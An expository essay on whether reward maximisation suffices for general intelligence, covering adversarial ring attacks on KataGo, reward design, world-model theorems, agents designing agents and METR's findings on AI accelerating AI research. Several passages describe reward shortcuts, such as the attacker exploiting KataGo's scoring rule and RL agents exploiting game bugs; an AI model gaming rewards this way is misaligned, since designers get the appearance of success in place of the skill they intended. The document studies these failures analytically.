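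The researchers trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, playing first against weak early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

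The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo then loses the whole ring because it doesn't defend it in time. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

A comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that KataGo had this weakness because such rings were very rare in its games against itself, so training did little to reward a general way of handling them. An agent can earn a very high average reward without learning to handle situations that hardly ever arise in training, and an opponent can then create those situations in every game.

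Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had begun to start a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, and another won 56% against a stronger network from May 2024, even with heavy search.
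- The researchers ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns to train. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of games when the defender used a moderate amount of search.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently. Ring attacks beat that program too.

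More search helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the attacks. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. In a comment on the LessWrong version, KataGo's developer attributes the variety of successful attacks to the enormous number of possible ring positions. The variants look much alike to a human and are about equally easy for a human to defend against, but the networks mostly learned to handle the versions they had encountered.

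KataGo was also a trained policy in these matches, so it could not learn from its defeats. In the nine rounds of training, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against, given enough search. Learning therefore helped against a familiar attacker, but it did not teach the defenders the general lesson that an amateur picks up from a short explanation.

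Requiring an agent to perform well even in the worst case is too strict, as a story by Legg and Hutter illustrates. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note whenever the player answers yes. An intelligent player soon answers yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive. To succeed in every environment, an agent would need luck or foreknowledge as well as intelligence.

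Tseng and colleagues use a more reasonable standard, under which a program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, but KataGo fails this one too. How much this damages premise 1 depends on which environments matter. Someone who wants a strong sparring partner can ignore an opponent that plays bizarrely and loses to beginners. But people who search for weaknesses are among the most important opponents a program that screens insurance claims will face.

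### Speed and shortcuts

Even in one environment, which of two agents performs better may depend on how long they run. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn. Another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns, the quick agent has 90 points and the explorer has 36. Their totals are equal at turn 640, and after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

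The usual way to settle such cases is a discount factor γ, like the one in the reward for gene copies. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when it is ten turns away and just over 0.004 when it is a hundred turns away, so the agent hardly plans beyond about 20 turns. That may be enough for noughts and crosses, but it is too short for many other tasks, and any fixed γ will be too short-sighted for some tasks. Legg and Hutter therefore leave γ out and limit the total reward each environment can give, so that how rewards are spread over time depends on the environment.

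Final score, lifetime reward and speed of learning can give three different rankings of the same agents. The claim that performing well is enough to make an agent an artificial general intelligence is weakest if only the final score counts, since an agent could reach a high score by trying a vast number of possible solutions. Benchmarks use different measures. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes, while researchers have often judged Atari agents by whether their scores reach a human baseline.

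High reward can also come from something other than the skill the designer intended. Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Without search, KataGo is still about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of KataGo's training budget.

The attacker beat KataGo by exploiting a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, an area does not count for a player while enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones are sure to be captured. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed as though it had already won, the attacker passed too, and the attacker had more points. The same attacker lost to human amateurs. When the researchers stopped KataGo from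 passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attack stopped working.

Wang and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so this agent did what they wanted. If the goal had been to produce a strong Go player by rewarding victories over KataGo, the same result would be a failure despite the almost perfect score. Alexander mentions other shortcuts, such as RL agents that exploit bugs in video games. He also cites image classifiers that learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours, which is the same problem outside RL.

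### What broad competence does guarantee

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works.

The environments have a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent receives a goal rather than a reward function. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching state 5 and then state 9, or a choice between two such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so a smaller δ means a more competent agent.

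A *world model* here is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can work out each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an action sometimes opens a door, and the agent's goal is to try it 100 times and win a bet on the result. Before trying, the agent presses a red button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than k times. A highly competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so if it switches from blue to red when k reaches about 30, we can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time. The agent could not choose this well for every k unless its policy contained that information.

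For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075, and for n = 10,001 it is at most about 0.0075. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and the same δ, it is about 0.015, so the agent may not represent the event as possible.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal in the required set. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that were competent only on average, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In this small environment at least, good average performance was enough for the method to recover a good model.

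*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may see only part of the state and may choose its actions at random. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the estimates are less precise. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

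The result gives premise 1 some support within a single environment. An accurate world model contains the information needed to plan for any well-defined goal there, including goals the agent has never been given. An agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals therefore has most of what it needs to achieve the others. However, the theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. It also assumes that the agent is competent at many goals, and an RL agent with a single reward, say for winning at chess, need not be. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not learn a world model.

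Having a world model also doesn't make an agent an AGI. An agent that had mastered the 20-state environment would satisfy the theorem even if it could do nothing else. Performing well after an environment changes takes knowledge that the agent did not need before. For example, an agent could achieve every goal in a room without knowing whether the thermometer follows the temperature or the temperature follows the thermometer, as long as the two always change together. If someone warmed the thermometer by hand, the agent would need to know which one follows the other.

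## Whether every task within human reach can be an RL environment

Premise 2 is that every task within human reach can be an RL environment. Most tasks look easy to turn into one because a panel of judges can score almost anything, but it is difficult to ensure that better work scores higher.

### Outcomes that real numbers cannot score

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) argues that RL cannot represent some tasks, simply because its rewards are real numbers. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that adding the same positive amount over and over, however small it is, eventually takes the total past any given number. A series of scores that rises by at least 1 at every step therefore cannot stay below a fixed score forever.

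Suppose each song in an endless series is far more beautiful than the one before, and one further song is far more beautiful than all of them. A judge wants to score the songs so that a far more beautiful song always gets at least 1 point more. The scores in the series then rise by at least 1 each time, so they eventually pass the score of the best song. Choosing different scores or a smaller fixed gap doesn't avoid this. Alexander calls a collection like this *non-Archimedean*.

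The judge can keep the songs in the right order by shrinking the gaps between their scores. If the songs in the series score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, none of them reaches 1, so the best song can score 1. But the 21st song then scores less than a millionth of a point more than the 20th, although it is far more beautiful. An agent would have almost no incentive to write the better song, especially if it took longer.

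Nobody knows whether musical beauty has this structure, so Alexander also gives a mathematical example. A series of theories begins with the usual axioms of arithmetic, and each new theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that each theory is stronger than the one before. Another theory, which adds the statement that all of these theories together are consistent, is stronger than every theory in the series. An environment could require an agent to write such theories, with proofs of their consistency, and reward it for their strength. Real-valued rewards would misrepresent some of the differences in strength. The task is contrived, but Alexander says that an AGI should at least be able to attempt it.

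He also quotes a survey on using RL to plan cancer treatment. No benefit should outweigh the patient's death, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so designers pick an arbitrary finite penalty.

Alexander argues that a very large number can't always replace an infinite reward, using an environment with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 on all other presses. An agent with unlimited time should never give up on the blue button, because every wait is finite and ends in an infinite reward.

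Now replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000:

| Latest blue payoff | Presses until the next one | What red would pay meanwhile | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| press 2¹⁰ | 1,024 | 1,024 | blue |
| press 2¹⁹ | 524,288 | 524,288 | blue |
| press 2²⁰ | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | red |

After press 2²⁰, the wait for the next million is so long that pressing red yields more reward, and each later wait is twice as long as the last. The agent will settle on red permanently, which is the wrong choice in the original task. A larger substitute only delays this; with a trillion, red becomes better after press 2⁴⁰.

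A designer could make the substitute grow, so that press 2ʲ pays 1,000,000 × 2ʲ and blue is always better. Alexander objects that this designer has worked out the right behaviour in advance and written it into the reward. The designer can do this here only because the environment is so simple.

### Finite lives, preferences and other numbers

The example depends on the agent having unlimited time. If it can make only N presses in its life, red can give a total reward of at most N, so if each blue reward is N + 1, a single one exceeds everything the agent could get from red. At one press per second, an 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion presses, so a blue reward of 3 billion would be enough. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the length of the agent's life, and does not have to work out the right behaviour first.

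The same reply applies to the songs. With finite sets of observations and actions and a limited number of turns, an agent can produce only finitely many sequences. A judge can rank any finite list from worst to best and score it 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alexander's theorem requires an infinite series, which no person will ever produce. His argument therefore applies to RL as he defines it, where interactions never end, but it gives no example of a task that people complete and that real-valued rewards cannot score.

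Finite and infinite rewards also differ when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that maximises expected reward would give up any finite amount for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite reward. People rarely want this. A surgeon who treated death as infinitely bad would never replace an arthritic hip, because an anaesthetic carries a small risk of death and arthritis carries hardly any. Patients accept that risk to be free of pain. A finite penalty for death may be arbitrary, because nobody knows the right figure, but some finite penalty describes these patients' choices better than an infinite one does.

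One of the two remedies Alexander himself suggests is preference-based RL, in which the agent learns which of two actions, or sequences of actions, is better. A listener can say that the 21st song is better than the 20th without saying by how much. But an agent that receives only comparisons gets no numerical reward, so it is not in an RL environment in the strict sense. A defender of premise 2 who relies on this remedy has to widen the definition of an RL environment, and premise 1 must then hold for the wider class too.

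The other remedy is to draw rewards from a richer number system:

- Formal Laurent series include infinite and infinitesimal quantities, such as 1/ε, which is larger than every real number. If death costs 1/ε and a day of nausea costs 5, no number of days of nausea is as bad as death. But Alexander proves that this system still cannot represent the ranking of mathematical theories.
- The hyperreal numbers are rich enough for that ranking. However, constructing them requires an object called a free ultrafilter, which logicians can prove exists but cannot exhibit, so they are of little use in a program.
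- The surreal numbers contain both of the other systems. Alexander considers a computable part of them the most promising candidate, but he hesitates to call it practical.

It is also unclear how much the choice of permitted rewards matters. Alexander and Pedersen (2021) point out in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* that RL with only the reward 0 is clearly too weak, while RL with only even integer rewards is equivalent to RL with all integer rewards, because a converter can halve or double every reward. They leave open whether allowing only 0 and 1 is as good as allowing all real numbers.

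A very simple reward may be enough for the sufficiency claim. If an AGI only has to reach the median human level, the reward for writing a song can be 1 if listeners rate it at least as highly as a typical person's song and 0 otherwise, without measuring exactly how good it is. An agent that reliably earns this reward writes songs at the required level. The reward gives it no incentive to improve further, but the median definition does not require that.

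### Several aims in one number

Most human tasks have more than one aim, and a single reward has to combine them. Silver and colleagues suggest a weighted sum. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that no set of weights will select some reasonable compromises. Consider three ways of drawing up the hospital rota:

| Rota | Savings | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
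| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If savings have weight w and fairness has weight 1 − w, rota A scores 10w, rota B scores 10(1 − w) and rota C always scores 4. For any w, A or B scores at least 5, so C never has the highest score, although many managers would choose it.

A single number can still rank C highest if it isn't a weighted sum. For example, if the reward is the lower of the two scores, C gets 4 and the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, where any gain in one aim outranks every possible gain in another. No real-valued score can represent such an ordering if both aims vary continuously. But if safety and savings are whole numbers from 0 to 100, 101 × safety + savings puts every pair in the right order. Like the finite reply to the two-button example, this works because the lesser aim has a maximum.

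Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that separate rewards help an agent adapt when priorities change. An agent that receives separate rewards for savings and fairness can learn about both and adapt almost immediately if the manager starts to care more about fairness, while an agent that sees only the total has to learn again. This matters if AGI requires learning as efficiently as people do. However, the environment could include the separate scores in its observations and still give a single reward, so the point is more about the design of the agent and the observations than about premise 2.

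Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when one reward is enough. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of lotteries over histories. The first four of their five conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness.* For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
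- *Independence.* Mixing the same chance of a third option into both A and B does not change which is better.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same first step t to two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

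They prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if some reward function, together with a discount factor, reproduces the goal's ranking. This reward depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. The infinite reward in the two-button example violates continuity because no lottery between it and nothing is exactly as good as a sure reward of 1. Any chance of the infinite reward is better than a sure reward of 1, and a zero chance is worse.

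Premise 2 does not need the fifth condition. If a goal meets the first four, each history h has a value u(h), and a designer can reward the next step t with the change it makes in that value, u(h followed by t) − u(h). Bowling and colleagues note that this requires a memory of the whole history, which a real agent or observer may not have, but an environment in Alexander's sense receives the whole history.

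An environment may need to remember the agent's earlier actions to reward a task correctly. Suppose a driver may keep to the left or to the right, as long as she does the same on every road. If each reward depends only on the current road and side, and both consistent habits earn the maximum, then switching sides from road to road earns the maximum too. An environment that remembers the earlier roads can penalise the switch. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that rewards based only on the latest experience cannot express some tasks, and gives an efficient way to identify such tasks.

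The other conditions do exclude some human attitudes. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into each option, so this pattern violates independence. These people may be making a mistake, but Abel and colleagues treat sensitivity to risk as a legitimate goal that these conditions exclude.

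Abel and colleagues also question completeness, because values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. The designer of a reward function for the rota has to decide how much fairness would justify giving up a given saving, even if the nurses have no view on this, and so ranks options that the nurses leave unranked. This does limited harm if the reward function matches the nurses' preferences wherever they have them, because an agent that maximises it will then never pick a rota when the nurses consider another available rota better.

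### Environments that simulate the agent

An ordinary environment reacts only to what the agent has done. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) considers environments that also react to what the agent *would* do. An *extended environment* is a function μ(π, h) that takes the agent π as well as the history h. It can run a copy of the agent in an imaginary situation and base the real agent's reward on the result.

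In their example Tempting Button, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. If there is a button, pushing it earns +1 and not pushing it earns −1. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect that turn's reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to determine what it would do if the room contained a button. The reward is −1 if the copy would push it and +1 if it would not.

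An agent that always pushes earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, while an agent that never pushes earns −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5, so the best policy is never to push. Alexander and his co-authors ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns each, and all four averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 per turn. An agent received a reward each time it pushed a button, and nothing it could observe connected its habit of pushing with its losses in the other rooms. To discover the connection, it would have had to consider its own hypothetical behaviour.

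Another of their environments gives a reward of +1 when the agent acts as it would have acted if all its past rewards had been 0, and −1 otherwise. An agent that worked this out might start to ignore rewards because it was rewarded for doing so, and it is unclear whether that would count as ignoring them.

Ordinary RL scores miss this kind of difference between agents. Suppose one agent always takes action a. A second agent does the same, except that it would take action b if it found that its first action had been b, which never happens because its first action is always a. The two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment, so they get the same universal intelligence score. But an extended environment can simulate the impossible history and give a reward of 1 to the first agent and 0 to the second. Rewinding an ordinary environment to try another path would not reproduce this,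 since the real agent would remember the first path. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose a second score that uses the same formula but sums over extended environments.

For any one agent, though, an extended environment is an ordinary one. Once π is fixed, the simulation is part of a rule that turns histories into percepts. Different agents face different rules, and this is why maximising reward can mislead. The rule for the agent that never pushes always gives +1 in rooms without buttons, so this agent seems to make a mistake every time it leaves a button alone. Yet it earns far more reward than the agent that always pushes.

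Nobody can run a copy of a person, so Tempting Button in its exact form is not yet a task within human reach. People do face others who predict their behavior. For example, a shop owner may leave an employee alone with the till only if she thinks he would not steal. But she bases her prediction on what she has seen and heard of him, which an ordinary environment can represent. This case is therefore not a counterexample to Premise 2.

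Software agents are different because anyone who has the program can copy it. A company that tests a copy of an agent on simulated temptations before letting the original handle money has built an extended environment. An agent could do well at every human task and still do badly in this environment.

### Agents that design agents

Alexander's reply to Silver and colleagues concerns designing RL agents, a task that some people can do. He means writing the code for a new agent. An agent that only updates its own behaviour has not designed an agent, just as someone who reads a book has not designed a human being.

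Testing RL agents on human abilities one at a time leads to a regress. Suppose researchers show that RL agents can learn chess. People can also design agents that learn chess, so researchers must next show that RL agents can design them too, then that RL agents can design agents that design chess learners, and so on without end. Alexander concludes that this method cannot establish that RL leads to AGI.

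The regress is less damaging if an AGI has to go only as far as people can. People have built programs that design learning algorithms, but probably no one could deliberately build the tenth level of the series. A single skill may also cover many levels, since a programmer who can write a program that writes programs does not need a new skill for each further level.

Alexander looks for a way to cut the regress short with an environment that rewards a parent agent for the quality of its child. It uses a function f that gives every RL agent a score, and it repeats four steps:

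1. It picks a pseudo-random number k.
2. It asks the parent to use k keystrokes to write a child agent, together with a mathematical proof that the child really is an agent.
3. It gives a reward of −1 if the parent fails to do this.
4. Otherwise, it measures the child with f and gives the parent that score as its reward.

At first the parent types gibberish and gets −1 each time. Much later it happens to type a valid answer, which consists of an agent that always takes action 0 and a proof that a constant function cannot get stuck in an endless loop. The parent gets a reward of 0.000000000013 and can then look for better children.

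The fixed number of keystrokes acts as a time limit and stops the parent from mass-producing trivial children. Suppose a child worth 1 point takes 10 keystrokes, while any better child takes at least 100 and is worth at most 2 points. If the parent could choose how many keystrokes to spend on each child, it could earn 100 points from 1,000 keystrokes by repeating the trivial child, but at most 20 by designing better ones. When the environment sets the number, the parent gains nothing by finishing early.

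The parent must prove that the child is a genuine agent because some programs never respond. If f tests the child on a set of tasks and the child gets stuck in an endless loop, the test never finishes and the parent never receives its next percept. The environment can't check this itself, since Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can tell from source code alone whether an arbitrary program is a genuine agent.

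Alexander considers two simpler schemes and rejects both. The first would reward the parent for typing an existing agent's code word for word, which would require no ingenuity. The second would reward the agent for typing its *own* code, which he tentatively argues no environment can teach. Suppose that the agent has source code k and the environment rewards it for acting differently from the agent with code k. The agent can never do this. If it knew both that k was its code and that it was a genuine agent, it could run k, see what it was about to do, and do something else, so it cannot know both.

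The hard part is finding a suitable f. The universal intelligence score is not computable, and it is unclear whether its computable approximations measure what Silver and colleagues mean by a powerful agent. To cover the whole regress, f would also have to measure how well the child designs agents of its own, which requires scoring the grandchildren, then their children, and so on. The calculation never ends unless each generation gets a smaller budget.

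Alexander combines the question of whether RL can learn to design good RL agents with the question of whether people can design good enough ones:

| | People can design good enough RL agents | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| RL can learn to design them | strong evidence for the conjecture of Silver and colleagues | RL is not a practical path to AGI for people |
| RL cannot | RL cannot lead to AGI | RL is not a practical path to AGI for people |

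The bottom-left outcome would refute the conjecture only if an AGI must be able to design RL agents. Alexander thinks it must, because he believes an AGI should be able to do whatever people can, including what large, well-funded teams do with supercomputers. But the median person cannot design an RL agent. By the median standard, a system could be an AGI without this ability, and RL might produce such a system.

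### What machines can now design

In 2021, Alexander suggested running the best available RL agents in his environment to see what children they produced. He doubted that the children would be better than their parents, and wrote that it would be "most astonishing" if they were. Machines have since designed RL algorithms that beat the best hand-designed ones.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) asked whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic RL concepts from data. The major success came with *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*. David Silver and Satinder Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, were on the team.

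The method trains a population of agents in many environments. All the agents use the same learning rule, a neural network that determines how experience changes their policies and predictions. The method adjusts this network so that agents that learn by it earn more reward. The result is a learning rule that a new agent can use in a new environment, rather than a strategy for one game.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They report that agents using it averaged 13.86 on those games, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1. This beat every earlier rule. Disco57 also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks, including the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, discovered with a more varied set of environments, performed even better. The researchers didn't specify what the rule's agents should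 predict, but the agents came to predict useful things such as upcoming large rewards.

The set-up resembles Alexander's environment, with the child agents' rewards in the role of f. It shows that such a signal can lead to better learners than experts had designed, at least for video games and similar tasks. However, the designer here is an optimisation procedure that adjusts a network's weights, not an RL agent that writes code and proofs, and people chose the network's structure, the environments and the measure of success. The result answers Alexander's question of whether a reward can drive the design of good RL agents, but only partly answers his question of whether an RL agent can learn to design them.

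Language models now design algorithms by writing code, which is closer to the task he described. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find new learning algorithms for games with hidden information. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs and an evolutionary search keeps the best. These algorithms outperformed the best existing ones, and one of them, VAD-CFR, uses mechanisms that are unintuitive to people.

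The same kind of model now does a large part of AI research more generally. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every four months, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

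AI is also speeding up the development of its successors. METR studied this at the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR found the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

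Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that doubling the overall pace of research requires speeding up the researchers' own work about tenfold. Research also depends on computing power, which AI has not increased as much, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold.

Each generation of models thus helps to build the next, which is Alexander's regress in practice, although people still take part at every level.

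The models are much weaker at research tasks that call for judgement. In METR's November tests, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic, because skill at coding and running experiments can speed up research a great deal while people still choose what to investigate.

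RL alone does not explain these abilities, because it builds on what the models have already learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Its contribution is clearest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes RL easy to apply. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which requires working without external tools. Recent RL training has not emphasised this skill, and Epoch AI suggests that this may be the reason, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

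Alexander anticipated the objection that RL might merely help people build an AGI. He replied that this would not make RL a direct path to AGI, any more than inventing the sail amounted to discovering America. A model trained partly by RL that writes a new learning algorithm plays a more direct role than the sail did. But pretraining also contributed to the model's achievement, so it does not show that reward was enough.

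Tasks that require judgement can be turned into RL environments. In METR's evaluation task, for example, the instructions are an observation, the model's design is an action, and the researchers' score can serve as a reward. But these rewards arrive slowly. A computer can mark millions of sums in the time a researcher takes to judge one design, and it may take years to find out whether a new line of research was worth pursuing. An agent that needs as many attempts as the one that learned arithmetic would never receive enough of these rewards to learn from them.

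## How far success in some environments carries over to others

Researchers can test an agent in only a limited number of environments, whereas premise 1 covers every environment that matters. If an agent succeeds in all of n environments drawn at random from a large collection, we can be 95% confident that it would fail in at most about 3/n of the collection. With sixty successes out of sixty, for example, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. But the rule applies only to the collection that supplied the sample, so solving sixty random mazes gives no evidence about whether an agent can draw up hospital rotas.

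### From new levels to new games

Early RL studies often tested an agent on the same game it had trained on, so it could earn a high score by memorising what to do. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) measured this problem in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 simple video games. A program generates each game's levels, which have the same rules but different layouts. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on the full range of levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much worse on unseen levels than on their training levels. In some games, the gap closed only when the training set reached about 10,000 levels.

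In another experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order, as in an arcade game. They became good at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes agents that had to handle new games as well as new levels. The games took place in XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Each task combined a landscape, a set of other players and a goal, which the agent received as text. A goal might be to stand near a purple cube, or to see an opponent without being seen. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

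DeepMind kept some games out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agents earned some reward in every computer-generated test task except a handful that even a human could not do. DeepMind calls this "participation", though it requires more than acting by the rules, which an agent can do without earning any reward. DeepMind counted one agent as better than another only if it did better at every percentile, from its worst tasks to its best, rather than ranking agents by average score. This guards against the weakness in premise 1, that an agent can have a good average and still fail some tasks completely.

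When the XLand agents met an unfamiliar task, they often experimented, moving objects around until something earned a reward. With 30 minutes of extra training, they learned complex new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes their successor, AdA, which adapted to new tasks without extra training. The tasks now had hidden rules, for example that two objects turn into a third when they touch, and the agent had several attempts at each task. AdA used its early attempts to find out the rules and its later ones to exploit them. Its training had rewarded it for learning quickly, and it adapted to unseen tasks about as quickly as people did. While it adapted, its network's weights stayed fixed and only the contents of its memory changed. AdA is therefore a trained policy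 in the sense that its developers had finished adjusting it, but it still learned from experience.

Both kinds of agent were confined to XLand, where every task had the same basic physics and controls. Their results support conclusions about other XLand tasks, but the agents would have needed a different body and a different way of receiving goals to do tasks outside XLand.

### Language models in many environments

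Language models can attempt a much wider range of tasks because people can describe most tasks in words. A language model's RL environment usually consists of an instruction, some software tools and a program that checks the result and returns a reward. In one environment the model might plan a trip within a budget, and in another it might repair a faulty program.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained in more than 1,800 such environments, many of them built by language models. To test whether the training carried over, the researchers took a version of the model that had not yet been through RL and trained it only on these synthetic tasks. It improved substantially on all three outside benchmarks they used, which involve serving customers and operating unfamiliar software.

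The comparison model, trained with RL only in programming and web search environments, did no better on the three benchmarks than the model without RL, even though programming and search are broad skills that could plausibly have helped. In this case, the variety of the environments seems to have mattered more than RL itself, although the synthetic tasks also resembled the benchmarks more closely than programming did.

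Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of varied training environments more directly in *RLVE*. They built 400 environments that generate problems and adjust the difficulty to the model's current level. They started with a small model that had already been through extensive RL for reasoning. Training it in all 400 environments together raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original RL training instead raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. Adding environments consistently improved the results. Still, 3.37 points is a modest gain from 400 environments, and the benchmarks, like the environments, consist of problems with checkable answers.

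Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared models before and after RL, both in the areas used for training and in others. The models improved substantially on tasks similar to the training tasks, but the gains were inconsistent and sometimes vanished in areas that require a different pattern of reasoning.

These results resemble Procgen's on a larger scale. Agents carry over more of what they learn when their training is more varied, and they carry over the most to tasks like the ones they trained on. None of the results shows that an agent can train in enough environments to manage in all the others.

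### What pretraining contributes

A language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text before RL training begins, including text about travel, software, poker and customer complaints. If it later does well in an unfamiliar environment, it may be relying on what it learned from that text rather than from RL.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, raised it by 21.4 points. The researchers argue that the model had already picked up a useful habit in pretraining, working through problems by writing computer code, and that the RL training made this habit more frequent. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families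 that lacked the habit.

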